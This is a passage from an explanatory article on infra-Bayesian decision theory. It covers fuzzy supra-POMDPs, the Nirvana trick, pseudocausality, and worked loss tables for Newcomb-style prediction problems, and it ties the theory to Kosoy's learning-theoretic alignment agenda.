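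The expected loss under a contribution is the sum of each outcome's loss times the number the contribution assigns to that outcome. The expected loss under a supracontribution is the largest expected loss among its members. Losses are never negative, so a contribution can't have a higher expected loss than one that assigns at least as large a number to every outcome. The added points therefore don't change the worst case, and everything Gelb proved about credal sets in terms of worst-case loss still holds.

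Other supracontributions don't come from any credal set. One example is the region with corners at (0, 0), (0.8, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0.5). Its only distribution is the fair coin, (0.5, 0.5), but it also contains the point (0.8, 0), which does not lie below the fair coin.

Gelb describes supracontributions as *fuzzy* sets of distributions, in which each distribution has a degree of membership between 0 and 1. This degree is the largest p for which the supracontribution contains p times the distribution. In the last example, the fair coin has degree 1. The distribution (1, 0), which makes the first outcome certain, has degree 0.8, because 0.8 is the largest p for which the region contains (p, 0).

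The degree to which the true distribution belongs determines how strong a guarantee the agent has. At degree p, the true expected loss is at most the worst-case loss divided by p. At degree 1, this is the usual guarantee for credal sets. At degree 0.8, the bound is a quarter higher, and at degree 0 there is no bound.

The rest of the theory changes very little, and the minimax rule stays the same. A *semi-environment* is like an environment but gives a contribution over the next observations instead of a distribution. A set of semi-environments generates a *fuzzy law*, which maps each policy to a supracontribution over destinies.

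Gelb reads the missing mass as the probability of a contradiction. If a contribution's numbers add up to 0.99, then with probability 0.01 the agent does something the hypothesis rules out. No outcome is compatible with that, so none receives the 0.01. The supracontribution ⊥, which contains only the zero contribution, means that nothing can happen next. The conversion turns an empty credal set into ⊥.

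### A model in which nature guesses the policy

Gelb represents a Newcombian problem as a *fuzzy supra-POMDP*, which uses supracontributions where a crisp supra-POMDP uses credal sets.

1. The hidden state consists of a predicted policy and the observations so far in the episode. The agent sees only the latest observation.
2. At the start of an episode, nature may choose any policy as the prediction. The agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about this choice.
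3. As long as the agent acts as the predicted policy would, the prediction stays the same, and ν gives the probability of the next observation for an agent with that policy.
4. If the agent's action departs from the predicted policy, the transition is ⊥ and the process halts.
5. When the episode ends, nature chooses a new prediction and the next episode starts afresh.

The model allows nature to predict the agent's policy incorrectly, but the agent plans for the worst case, and a wrong prediction is usually not the worst case. Suppose that nature predicts the wrong policy and the agent's behaviour exposes the error with probability 0.3. Then 0.3 of the probability mass disappears, which for the agent is as good as having no loss in that part of the future. Since nature's role in the model is to make the loss high, it generally does best to predict the policy correctly and keep all the mass.

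Nature can always choose a correct prediction, which gives the agent the same loss as in the original problem. The worst-case loss in the model is therefore at least as high as the true loss. It can be higher if a wrong prediction would increase the agent's loss and the agent never gets to show that it is wrong, as happens in one version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes.

The model also covers predictors that make mistakes. The errors are then part of ν, which might, for example, give a person who takes one box a 1 per cent chance of finding it empty. Nature guesses the policy that goes into ν, and the agent can still assume that this guess is right.

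### The Nirvana trick

An earlier version of this idea appears in the 2020 posts. Diffractor and Vanessa wrote a predicted policy into each environment and added the rule that an agent who deviates from that policy goes to "Nirvana", a state of very high or infinite reward. Murphy, their name for nature, always avoids that outcome, and so picks the environment whose predicted policy matches the agent's.

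The agent believes it could reach Nirvana, a state of infinite reward, by surprising the predictor. Kosoy pointed out on AXRP that this belief, though it sounds delusional, is consistent with everything the agent will ever observe, since a good predictor is never wrong and the agent never reaches Nirvana. She and Appel later found a more natural way to express it. If the set of possible next states is empty, the worst case is a minimum over nothing, which is infinite by the usual convention. Infinite reward then only means that something is impossible. One of the two wrote in a later review of the introduction that the trick now "pops straight out when you make all the math as elegant as possible".

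*Belief functions and decision theory* gives Nirvana infinite reward, which deters Murphy from every wrong prediction that has any chance of being exposed, but complicates the mathematics. The alternative is to count Nirvana as a reward of 1, the most an agent can ordinarily get, at every later step. This fits better with learning theory, but it may not deter wrong predictions if exposure is very unlikely or far in the future. Gelb's version behaves like this alternative, because mass that disappears has a loss of 0 from then on, which is the lowest loss an agent can ordinarily have.

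The trick requires deterministic policies. Suppose an agent's loss is 0.8 whatever it does and whatever anyone predicts. If it could choose between two actions by tossing a private coin, it would contradict any single prediction half the time. Half the mass would disappear, and its expected loss would appear to fall to 0.4, although its situation was no better. The problem is worse with infinite reward, because any chance of a contradiction makes the expected reward infinite. Gelb's agents avoid this by treating a coin as part of the environment, so that the action nature has to predict is "consult the coin".

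A reader of the introduction asked whether the trick would fail for an agent that doesn't assume the worst. The reply was that an agent that assumes the best would need the reverse, with a mispredicted agent going to hell, so that the best case is also one in which the prediction is right. The outcome assigned to a misprediction must therefore suit the agent's decision rule, and Gelb's value of 0 for missing mass suits an agent that minimises its largest loss.

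### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, a person faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1 million or nothing. The person can take only the opaque box ("one-box") or take both ("two-box"). Beforehand, a predictor put the million in the opaque box if it expected the person to one-box, and left the box empty otherwise. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Newcomb's Problem* stress that the boxes were sealed before the person came in, so the choice can't change their contents.

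Under *causal decision theory*, a person considers only what each action would cause. Taking both boxes gives $1,000 more whatever is in the opaque box, so the person two-boxes. Under *evidential decision theory*, a person chooses the action with the highest expected value conditional on choosing it. One-boxing is strong evidence that the million is there. The predictor in the lecture notes is right 99 per cent of the time, so one-boxers expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while two-boxers expect $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000. An evidential decision theorist therefore one-boxes.

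Gelb assumes a perfect predictor and gives the agent a loss of 0 if it gets the $1 million and 1 if it gets only $1,000. Nature can make one of two predictions.

| Agent's policy | Nature predicts one-boxing | Nature predicts two-boxing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1 million, loss 0 | Contradiction, loss 0 | 0 |
| Two-box | Contradiction, loss 0 | $1,000, loss 1 | 1 |

In Newcomb's problem, the agent takes only the opaque box. A causal decision theorist hopes to get $1,001,000 by taking both boxes when the predictor expected them to take one. In Gelb's model this outcome is a contradiction, so the agent doesn't count it as a payoff of that amount.

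A reader of an earlier explanation of the theory asked whether this was just evidential decision theory with no credence in a mistaken predictor, and was told that for Newcomb's problem it was. Gelb notes that her model of the problem is equivalent to an ordinary environment in which taking one box pays $1 million and taking both pays $1,000. A classical learner that played repeatedly and had this environment among its hypotheses could learn to one-box too. Newcomb's problem is therefore a useful check on the model, but it can't show that infra-Bayesianism adds anything.

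### XOR blackmail

In XOR blackmail, it is evidential decision theory that gives the bad advice. A house has termites with probability 0.01, and they would do $1 million of damage. A blackmailer knows whether the termites are there and can predict the owner. The blackmailer writes a letter saying that exactly one of two things is true:

- There are no termites, and you will pay me $1,000.
- There are termites, and you will not pay me.

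The blackmailer sends the letter only if it is truthful. ("XOR" is the logician's name for "exactly one of the two".)

An owner who pays on receiving the letter gets it whenever there are no termites, and so pays $1,000 with probability 0.99. If there are termites, the letter would be false, so this owner doesn't receive it but still suffers the $1,000,000 in damage. An owner who refuses to pay gets the letter only if there are termites. The average cost is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 for the owner who pays and $10,000 for the one who refuses. Paying adds $990 to the average cost because the owner's policy doesn't affect whether there are termites.

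An evidential decision theorist who receives the letter pays. Given the letter, paying is conclusive evidence that the house has no termites, and refusing is conclusive evidence that it does, so the choice looks like losing $1,000 or losing $1 million. A causal decision theorist refuses, reasoning that paying can't remove termites.

Gelb sets the loss at 0 if nothing happens, 0.001 for paying and 1 for the damage. The contributions matter here because a wrong prediction is revealed only if the letter arrives.

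| Agent's policy | Nature predicts paying | Nature predicts refusing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099 | 0.99 × 0 = 0, with 0.01 missing | 0.01099 |
| Refuse | 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, with 0.99 missing | 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 | 0.01 |

In one cell, the agent's policy is to pay, but nature predicts that it will refuse. With probability 0.99 there are no termites, no letter comes and the loss is 0. With probability 0.01 there are termites and the letter arrives, but the agent then pays, which contradicts the prediction, so that 0.01 disappears. The cell is therefore a contribution with a total mass of 0.99, which is neither a probability distribution nor zero.

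The agent refuses to pay, since a loss of 0.01 is less than 0.01099. When the agent refuses, either prediction by nature gives it its true loss, so the tie between them is harmless here. Wrongly predicting that the agent pays removes 0.99 of the mass, but that mass belongs to the cases without termites, which would have added no loss anyway.

### Counterfactual mugging

Both traditional theories fail in the third problem. A mugger who can predict the agent's choices tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the mugger asks for $100. If it lands tails, the mugger gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on heads.

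An agent that would pay gains 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 on average, and one that would refuse gains nothing. But once the coin has landed heads, causal and evidential decision theorists both refuse to pay. The causal decision theorist refuses because paying would only cause the loss of $100. The evidential decision theorist already knows that the coin landed heads, so paying would be no evidence of getting the $10,000. Kosoy remarked on AXRP that people who follow these theories would gladly commit before the toss to paying, but cannot do so without some outside means of binding themselves.

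On Gelb's scale, winning $10,000 has a loss of 0, losing $100 has a loss of 1, and ending up with nothing has a loss of 100/101, or about 0.990.

| Agent's policy | Nature predicts paying | Nature predicts refusing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.990 = 0.495, with 0.5 missing | 0.5 |
| Refuse | 0.5 × 0 = 0, with 0.5 missing | 0.5 × 0.990 + 0.5 × 0.990 = 0.990 | 0.990 |

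The agent pays. Nature comes close to preferring the wrong prediction, which gives the agent an expected loss of 0.495, compared with 0.5 for the correct one. If nature predicts refusal, the agent gets nothing on tails, which is almost the worst outcome on the scale. But on heads the agent exposes the error by paying, and nature gives up the loss of 1 that a correct prediction would have caused there.

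The agent pays even after seeing heads because it chose a policy for the whole episode. If it reconsidered at that point and ignored the tails outcome, it would refuse, as the other agents do. An agent that updates as it goes can avoid this by keeping an offset, as the implemented agent does, so the $10,000 it would have received on tails still counts in favour of paying.

People disagree about whether paying is rational. Someone who has seen the coin land heads will never get anything back for the $100. A causal decision theorist can accept that people who pay do better on average and still deny that this person should pay. Gelb defines the best policy by its average result over both sides of the coin, calculated before the toss, and paying does better by that standard. The calculation shows that the infra-Bayesian agent meets the standard without establishing that the standard is right.

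*Updateless decision theory* applies the same standard, since its agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it learned anything. Kosoy said on AXRP that nobody had fully formalised this idea before infra-Bayesianism. *Belief functions and decision theory* proves that, with infinite reward for contradictions, an infra-Bayesian agent given a single policy-dependent environment chooses the same policy as updateless decision theory. If the agent is given a set of such environments, it chooses the policy with the best worst case over the set.

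The post extends this treatment to other standard puzzles. In one, Death in Damascus, Death waits in whichever city it predicts a person will go to, and the person can pay for a coin toss that Death can't foresee. In another, the absent-minded driver, a driver has to choose at a junction without remembering whether he has already passed an identical one. This puzzle didn't fit the theory at the time because the theory assumes that an agent knows its own history.

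### What repetition adds

Philosophers usually discuss these problems as single decisions. Gelb repeats them over many episodes, because an agent can only learn from repetition. In each of the three problems, the best policy in the model is the same for any number of episodes, and its average loss per episode equals the lowest possible loss in the original problem.

Suppose an agent faces the predictor and has one of these models among any number of hypotheses. Its observations are then those the model would produce if nature always predicted correctly, so its true loss can exceed the best guarantee under the model by at most its regret. If the regret tends to zero, the agent must act as recommended in the tables in all but a vanishing share of episodes. It can do this without being told which decision theory to follow or knowing how the predictor works.

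How soon this happens depends on how much a mistake adds to the loss. If the agent follows the worse policy in a fraction f of the episodes, its average regret is at least f times the difference between the two losses.

| Problem | Extra loss per mistake | Share of mistakes possible at an average regret of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | 1 | 5% |
| Counterfactual mugging | 0.490 | About 10% |
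| XOR blackmail | 0.00099 | 100% |

An agent with an average regret of 0.05 may therefore still pay the blackmailer every time. To limit payment to 5 per cent of episodes, its average regret would have to fall to about 0.00005. That would take a million times as many episodes, even if average regret fell in proportion to one over the square root of the number of episodes, the faster of the two rates proved for supra-MDPs. Paying adds so little regret because the loss scale has to cover $1 million of damage, which is 1,000 times the $1,000 payment.

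Repetition also makes wrong predictions less useful to nature, because mass that disappears in one episode is missing from all later ones. If nature keeps predicting that a paying agent will refuse the blackmailer, only 0.01 of the mass disappears in the first episode. But about 0.37 is left after 100 episodes and less than 0.01 after 500, which is too little for nature to cause much loss.

### Where the model comes from

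In all these examples, someone who already understood the problem wrote the model. The state contains the predicted policy because the author knew there was a predictor, and ν contains the probabilities the predictor would produce. *Belief functions and decision theory* admits that its treatment of the puzzles is "cheating, in a sense" for this reason, and says it is much more interesting to ask whether an agent could learn such a problem from a suitably broad prior. The post adds that real agents don't know their complete policy for situations that never arise, and assumes this knowledge only to define an ideal.

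Repetition resolves part of that question, but only for an agent that already has the right model among its hypotheses. Kosoy said on AXRP that an agent facing a predictor always has such a model available, in which something in its surroundings acts on predictions and the agent has Knightian uncertainty about what they are. She also said that agents converge to the updateless payoff, provided the relevant hypothesis is in the prior. But a general-purpose prior might not include the model, even though it exists mathematically, or might not give it enough weight for the agent to learn it in a reasonable time.

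The size of the models is another obstacle. Gelb's construction needs a separate state for each combination of a policy the agent could have in an episode and a sequence of observations. Newcomb's problem has only two policies. But in an episode of ten decisions, with two actions and two possible observations each time, a policy has to specify an action in 1,023 situations, so there are 2¹⁰²³ policies, a number with 308 digits. A practical agent would need a more compact description of what the predictor responds to, such as "whether I would pay".

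## When does the theory give the wrong answer to a prediction problem?

Even an agent that has the right model among its hypotheses can go wrong if both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. The small box still holds $1,000, but the agent now sees whether the large box holds $1 million or nothing before it chooses, so its policy has to cover both cases. Under policy 1-2, the agent takes only the large box if it is empty and both boxes if it is full. Policy 2-1 is the reverse. The other two policies are 1-1, always taking only the large box, and 2-2, always taking both. Nature can predict any of the four. Gelb works through three versions of the problem in *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*.

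### The empty-box version

Here the predictor leaves the large box empty if and only if it expects the agent to take both boxes on finding it empty. The best policy is 1-2, which means taking only the large box if it is empty and both boxes if it is full. An agent with this policy always finds the large box full and leaves with $1,001,000, because it would take only the large box even if it were empty, absurd as that sounds. Gelb assigns a loss of 0 to $1,001,000, about 0.001 to $1 million and 1 to $1,000. In the table, brackets mark a contradiction between the agent's action and nature's prediction, which again counts as 0.

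| Agent's policy | Nature predicts 1-1 | 1-2 | 2-1 | 2-2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-1 | 0.001 | (0) | (0) | (0) | 0.001 |
| 1-2 | (0) | 0 | (0) | (0) | 0 |
| 2-1 | 0.001 | (0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2-2 | (0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agent chooses 1-2, which is correct. If nature wrongly predicts that the agent would take both boxes on finding the large one empty, the large box is empty and the agent takes only that box.

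### The full-box version

Now the predictor fills the large box if and only if it expects the agent to take only that box after seeing that it is full. Policies 1-1 and 2-1 both earn $1 million, a loss of 0. Policy 2-2 earns $1,000, a loss of 0.999, and policy 1-2 earns nothing, a loss of 1.

| Agent's policy | Nature predicts 1-1 | 1-2 | 2-1 | 2-2 | Worst case | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
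| 1-1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | (0) | 1 | 0 |
| 1-2 | (0) | 1 | (0) | (0) | 1 | 1 |
| 2-1 | 0 | (0) | 0 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0 |
| 2-2 | (0) | (0) | (0) | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The best guaranteed loss in the model is 0.999, although two policies have a true loss of 0. Suppose the agent follows 2-1, taking both boxes if the large box is empty and only the large box if it is full, while nature predicts 2-2. The large box is then empty, and the agent takes both boxes, as predicted. Because the agent never sees a full box, its actions never contradict the prediction. No probability mass disappears, so nature can present an empty box in every episode.

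Policies 2-1 and 2-2 tie. Gelb writes that the agent will learn to expect an empty box whatever its policy. That is true in the model's worst case, but an agent that happened to settle on 2-1 would find the box full every time if the predictor were real.

Kosoy notes that a variant of the problem can replace the tie with a wrong choice. For example, suppose the agent can also decline to play and receive $1,100, a loss of 0.9989. The lowest loss it can guarantee by playing is 0.999, so it declines and gives up $1 million for $1,100.

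### Pseudocausality

Gelb calls the condition that the full-box version violates *pseudocausality*. Let ν be a Newcombian problem, and let ν_π be the distribution over outcomes when the agent follows policy π and the predictor knows it. The support of this distribution, supp(ν_π), is the set of outcomes with a probability above zero. Let C_π be the set of outcomes in which every action is the one π would take, whatever the observations are. Then ν satisfies pseudocausality if it has an optimal policy π* such that, for every policy π,

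if supp(ν_π) ⊆ C_π*, then π is also optimal.

In at least one situation that arises under a bad policy, that policy must do something π* would not do.

In the full-box version, the only outcome of policy 2-2 is "empty box, take both, $1,000". This outcome is in C for policy 2-1 because 2-1 also takes both boxes when the large one is empty. But 2-2 is not optimal, so 2-1 can't be π*. The other optimal policy, 1-1, fails for the same reason, because the only outcome of 1-2 is "empty box, take one, nothing". In the empty-box version, π* is 1-2. Policy 1-1 takes one box when the large box is full, and policies 2-1 and 2-2 take both when it is empty. Policy 1-2 does neither, so the condition holds.

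Kosoy's name for the decision rule, *disambiguative decision theory*, helps explain why this condition matters. The agent's belief puts the possible outcomes of all policies into one set, without labelling which policy leads to which outcome. The agent has to infer this by ruling out outcomes in which it would have acted differently. In the full-box version, the $1,000 outcome comes from policy 2-2 but is also consistent with 2-1, so the agent can't tell which policy it belongs to.

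Kosoy calls Gelb's condition *stability* and uses "pseudocausality" for a stricter condition that doesn't depend on the losses. Under the stricter condition, if every outcome of one policy is also consistent with another, both policies must lead to the same distribution over outcomes. The empty-box version doesn't meet this condition. The outcome of 1-1 is taking only a full box, which is also consistent with 2-1, but 2-1 leads to an empty box. The agent still solves the problem, so the weaker condition is the relevant one here.

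### A predictor that sometimes errs

In the noisy version, the predictor fills the large box as before if it expects the agent to take only that box when it is full. If it expects the agent to take both, it still fills the large box with probability ε. Gelb requires ε to be below 0.999, because otherwise an agent that always took both boxes would find the large one full often enough to make that the best policy.

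If ε = 0.01 and the losses are 0 for $1,001,000, 0.001 for $1 million, 0.999 for $1,000 and 1 for nothing, then the true loss is 0.001 for 2-1 and 0.99 × 0.999 ≈ 0.989 for 2-2. The problem now satisfies pseudocausality, because an agent following 2-2 sometimes finds a full box and takes both, which an agent following 2-1 would never do.

One episode still does not separate the two policies. If the agent follows 2-1 and nature predicts 2-2, the box is empty with probability 0.99, and the agent's loss is then 0.999. With probability 0.01 the box is full and the agent takes only that box, which contradicts the prediction and removes this part of the probability mass. The worst-case loss is therefore 0.99 × 0.999 ≈ 0.989, the same as for 2-2.

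The tie breaks once there are two episodes. If nature makes the same wrong prediction n times, only 0.99ⁿ of the mass remains, about 0.37 after 100 episodes. A contribution assigns its numbers to complete sequences of episodes, so a contradiction in the last episode also cancels the losses in all the earlier ones. The average loss is therefore 0.999 × 0.99ⁿ. In long games, nature does better to predict correctly most of the time, because after about a hundred wrong predictions, each additional one removes more loss than it adds.

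| Episodes | Wrong predictions in the worst case | Worst-case loss of 2-1 | Worst-case loss of 2-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.903 | 0.989 |
| 100 | About 100 | 0.366 | 0.989 |
| 1,000 | About 99 | 0.037 | 0.989 |
| 10,000 | About 90 | 0.004 | 0.989 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.989 |

Taking only the full box wins in the long run, and its worst-case loss falls to its true loss. But this takes longer when the predictor is more accurate. If the error rate is one in a million, the agent needs about ten million episodes to reach the 0.037 that it reaches here after 1,000.

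The result also depends on the loss scale. Missing mass has a loss of 0, so adding a constant to every other loss makes a contradiction reduce the expected loss by more. Adding 99 to each loss in the single-episode game gives 2-1 an expected loss of 0.99 × 99.999 ≈ 98.999 under the wrong prediction and 99.001 under a correct one. The worst case for 2-1 is then 99.001, compared with 99.989 for 2-2, so the agent takes only the full box from the start.

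Adding a constant makes no difference to the other decision theories. Kosoy acknowledges that this is odd and suspects that learning makes it unavoidable, but has not yet given an argument. As the constant grows without limit, nature avoids every prediction that has any chance of exposure, as it does when contradictions carry infinite reward. Kosoy considers this limit incompatible with learning because it makes the agent's choice change abruptly. An error rate of one in a trillion would make the agent reject 2-2, but at an error rate of exactly zero the tie would return.

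### What repetition guarantees

By Gelb's theorem, pseudocausality is enough for the theory to give the right answer in the limit where the problem repeats forever and the agent becomes patient, meaning that its discount factor γ approaches 1. Let L* be the lowest possible expected loss per episode in the original problem, and let V(γ) be the lowest worst-case loss in the infra-Bayesian model. If the problem is pseudocausal, V(γ) tends to L* as γ approaches 1. Any family of policies whose worst-case loss in the model approaches V(γ) also has a true loss that approaches L*.

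The easy part of the proof is that V(γ) is at least L*, because a policy's loss in the model is never lower than its true loss.

For the other direction, suppose the agent follows π* in every episode, and nature makes a prediction that gives the agent an expected loss above L* in some episode. If no mass disappeared, the outcomes would be those of a policy that never visibly departs from π*. By pseudocausality that policy would be optimal, so the loss would be exactly L*. Every episode with an expected loss above L* must therefore remove some mass. Nature can make only finitely many different predictions, so there is a number s below 1 such that at most a fraction s of the mass survives each such episode. In the noisy version with π* = 2-1, s is 0.99.

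Choose any number m. The first m costly episodes carry at most 1 − γᵐ of the total weight, and by the time of any later ones, at most sᵐ of the mass is left. This gives

V(γ) ≤ L* + (1 − γᵐ) + sᵐ.

At γ = 0.999999 and m = 1,000, the bound for the noisy version is about 0.002, compared with a true optimum of 0.001. If m grows as γ approaches 1, but more slowly than 1/(1−γ), both extra terms vanish. Gelb's proof treats the number of costly episodes as fixed and takes the smaller of two similar bounds. Adding the two bounds also covers the case in which nature's choice of whether to mispredict depends on the result of a chance event.

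Repetition can change the answer even when there is no tie. In one of Kosoy's examples, the agent sees the result of a coin toss and presses one of three buttons. Button C pays $3. Buttons A and B pay $4 if the predictor expects the agent to press the same button after the other result, and nothing otherwise. The best policy is to press A after both results, or B after both. An agent that follows causal or evidential decision theory may press C instead. If it thinks all three buttons are equally likely after the other result, it expects only $1.33 from A.

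In a single episode, the infra-Bayesian agent also presses C. Suppose the loss is 0 for $4, 0.25 for $3 and 1 for nothing. If the agent always presses A, nature can predict A after heads but B after tails. Heads then gives a loss of 1, and tails gives a contradiction, which adds no loss, so the expected loss is 0.5. Always pressing C guarantees a loss of 0.25, so C is better. More episodes favor A, because each such wrong prediction removes half the probability mass. Over two episodes, A and C tie at 0.25, and over three, the worst-case loss of always pressing A falls to about 0.17.

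### How the decision theories compare

Gelb's comparison of the three decision theories on all six problems comes to the following.

| Problem | Causal | Evidential | Infra-Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Not optimal | Optimal | Optimal |
| XOR blackmail | Optimal | Not optimal | Optimal |
| Counterfactual mugging | Not optimal | Not optimal | Optimal |
| Transparent boxes, empty-box version | Not optimal | Undefined | Optimal |
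| Transparent boxes, full-box version | Not optimal | Undefined | Not optimal |
| Transparent boxes, noisy version | Not optimal | Not optimal | Optimal in the limit |

Evidential decision theory is undefined when it has to condition on an event of probability zero. In the empty-box version, for example, it requires the expected payoff of taking only the large box after seeing that it is empty, but that combination has probability zero if the predictor is perfect.

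"Optimal" here means having the lowest average loss when the predictor knows the policy. The table shows which theories do well by this standard, but not everyone accepts it. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz holds that with transparent boxes the rational choice is to take both, even when the large one is full, because this guarantees $1,000 more than taking one. He grants that people who take one box usually end up richer, but denies that this makes them rational.

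### Is this functional decision theory in code?

Gelb remarks that infra-Bayesian decision theory can be seen as an approximation to *functional decision theory*, which gives the optimal answer in all six problems. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes this theory as an alternative to causal and evidential decision theory. An agent that follows it chooses the output of its decision function that would lead to the best outcome, rather than the physical action that would. According to *Cheating Death in Damascus*, the theory relies on *subjunctive dependence*, meaning that all implementations of the same mathematical function must give the same result, even in imagined cases. So if a predictor runs the agent's decision function, the agent's choice of output also determines the prediction.

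In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy similarly described the infra-Bayesian agent's behaviour as "more or less equivalent" to functional decision theory. That description is fair for repeated problems that satisfy pseudocausality, but the two theories can give different answers in the full-box version and in single episodes such as the one with the buttons.

Gelb adds that the infra-Bayesian theory has the advantage of being well defined, in the sense that it can run as code in an agent that learns from its environment. Functional decision theory has a gap here, because an agent that compares outputs has to ask what would be true if its function returned something that, mathematically, it does not return. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, points out that this requires a theory of conditionals with impossible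 premises, and that proponents of functional decision theory admit they lack a satisfactory one. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* also grants that functional decision theory may be under-defined, but argues that well-defined variants can achieve its aims.

In Gelb's examples, however, this gap does no harm. The function ν specifies what happens under each policy, so a functional decision theorist only has to pick the policy with the lowest expected loss. A program could do this as easily as it could solve the infra-Bayesian model, and it would get the full-box version right. The infra-Bayesian agent's advantage is that it needs less information. It can start from the unlabelled set of outcomes, hold that set as one hypothesis among many, and learn whether to rely on it.

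Gelb's claim is true of the definitions, but no one has yet shown an agent doing this efficiently. In a discussion with a critic, Kosoy described infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning as a desideratum rather than a concrete algorithm. Kosoy added that nobody had proposed an algorithm with a good regret bound for the kind of process Gelb uses here, though one very likely exists. An agent could treat each whole policy as a single option and try them all, but the aim is to exploit regularities in the world. Planning with hidden states is PSPACE-hard even in the classical theory, so no fast general method is known. The one implemented agent knew the predictor's accuracy in advance.

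### Is the theory redundant?

Infra-Bayesianism and evidential decision theory give the same answer to Newcomb's problem but different answers to counterfactual mugging and XOR blackmail.

The critic in Kosoy's discussion objected to the Nirvana trick, asking why mispredictions should get an infinite reward instead of simply being crossed out. The critic thought the theory only returned what had been built into it, and that its failure with transparent boxes confirmed this. Kosoy answered that the newer formulation doesn't need the trick and that the real test is learning. Causal and evidential decision theory assume an agent that already knows how its world works. A classical agent that has to learn this fails to reach the best result in many repeated prediction problems. In counterfactual mugging, for instance, a learner that treats episodes as independent will find that paying after heads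 always costs $100 and brings nothing in return. An infra-Bayesian agent with low regret and the right model among its hypotheses will learn to pay.

This is a good answer to the charge that the theory does nothing, but it depends on the whole construction, not just on allowing probabilities to add up to less than 1. The blog post *Why Infrabayesian Epistemics Should Permit Winning At Causally-Weird Decision Theory Puzzles* (2025) tries to derive the agent's success from this shortfall, but leaves it uncertain whether the argument holds. It notes that Dempster–Shafer theory, an older account of uncertain evidence, also allows a shortfall. In that theory, though, the shortfall usually represents belief that the evidence doesn't assign to any particular outcome, not a contradiction.

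Another reader asked why not keep ordinary Bayesian beliefs and add updateless decision theory, since the examples seemed to count only against causal decision theory. The main reason given was realizability. The six problems are no reason to prefer the infra-Bayesian agent, because an updateless agent that knows ν solves all of them, including the full-box version. But that agent needs a prior over exact descriptions of its world, and in the real world such a prior doesn't include the true description.

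Kosoy, with some hesitation, doesn't count the full-box version as a failure. To succeed in it, an agent must stick to its policy even after seeing something that its hypothesis says can never happen, which Kosoy calls being "too updateless". A learning agent should instead discard the hypothesis and act on its remaining hypotheses. Everyone has to exclude some problems as unfair, such as one that rewards only agents who choose the alphabetically first option, and Kosoy would also exclude problems that violate pseudocausality.

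The critic thought learning agents should learn to solve such problems despite the difficulty. Kosoy suspected that an impossibility theorem prevented this, but immediately added a correction that narrows what such a theorem could cover. Under *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a related theory of agents that are part of the physical world, an agent would take only the large box in a repeated full-box game. It would still depart from updateless decision theory on other problems. Suppose the agent presses one of two buttons and then plays Newcomb's problem with a predictor that fills the large box only if the agent would take just that box whichever button it pressed. An updateless agent would take only the large box, but the physicalist agent might take both because it doesn't regard the agent that pressed the other button as itself.

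## How do the posts serve the learning-theoretic agenda, and what do they leave out?

Infra-Bayesian physicalism is one of several parts of Kosoy's agenda that Gelb's posts don't cover. Kosoy first described the agenda in 2018 and updated it in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), where she complains that people often confuse the agenda with infra-Bayesianism. She lists eighteen research directions there, the third of which is infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning.

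### From a theory of agents to an aligned AI

Kosoy wants a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents that alignment researchers could use much as cryptographers use their own theory. A cryptographer proves that a protocol is secure under certain assumptions, and then only has to check the assumptions. The proof guarantees nothing if an assumption is false, for example if a user's password is easy to guess. But a list of assumptions is easier to check than a long series of plausible steps, any of which could be wrong. With a similar theory of agents, researchers could prove that a design is aligned within a model, and then check whether the real system fits the model.

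She also expects the theory to help where nobody can prove anything. Experiments alone don't show how far their results carry over to new architectures or larger systems. Theory can also improve intuition without any calculation, as understanding heat and entropy does for an engineer who works on engines. Petillo makes the related point in *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy* that discussing questions such as what it means to have goals loosely lets anyone join in, but also makes the questions intractable.

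Kosoy argues that every basic question about agency matters for alignment, including subproblems such as non-realizability. In her view, an AI that lacks some important aspect of agency is probably too weak to protect humanity from unaligned AI. If it has that aspect but nobody understands why, it is probably unaligned itself, because few possible designs are aligned. This sets a very high standard for the theory, since any important gap could be fatal.

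Kosoy starts with AIXI, Hutter's idealised Bayesian agent, and lists five problems that a better theory has to solve.

| Problem | What is wrong with AIXI | What Gelb's posts supply |
|---|---|---|
| Limited computation | No computer can run it | Hypotheses that leave out detail, but no fast algorithm |
| Guarantees for the actual world | It does well only on average over possible worlds | Laws, regret and learnability, and a model of predictors |
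| Values | Its goal depends only on what it observes | Processes with hidden states, but no losses that depend on them |
| Cartesian privilege | Its hypotheses describe its own inputs and outputs, not the universe | The motivation only |
| Recognising agents | It gives no way to tell which systems are agents, or what they want | Nothing |

Gelb's posts contribute mainly to the second problem. They express hypotheses as crisp causal laws, use the minimax rule as the standard of optimality, and define learning as vanishing regret.

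Kosoy has other approaches to non-realizability. One relies on a preference for simple hypotheses. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed that a version of Solomonoff induction, which gives more weight to shorter programs, can learn the predictable part of a sequence even if no program can produce the whole. Such a learner could find out that every other digit is 0 even if the remaining digits follow no computable rule. But this result is about prediction, and in 2023 Kosoy listed as an open problem how to extend it to agents that act. Another approach allows regret to grow in proportion to the distance between the truth and the nearest hypothesis. Kosoy shows how to restate this approach in infra-Bayesian terms.

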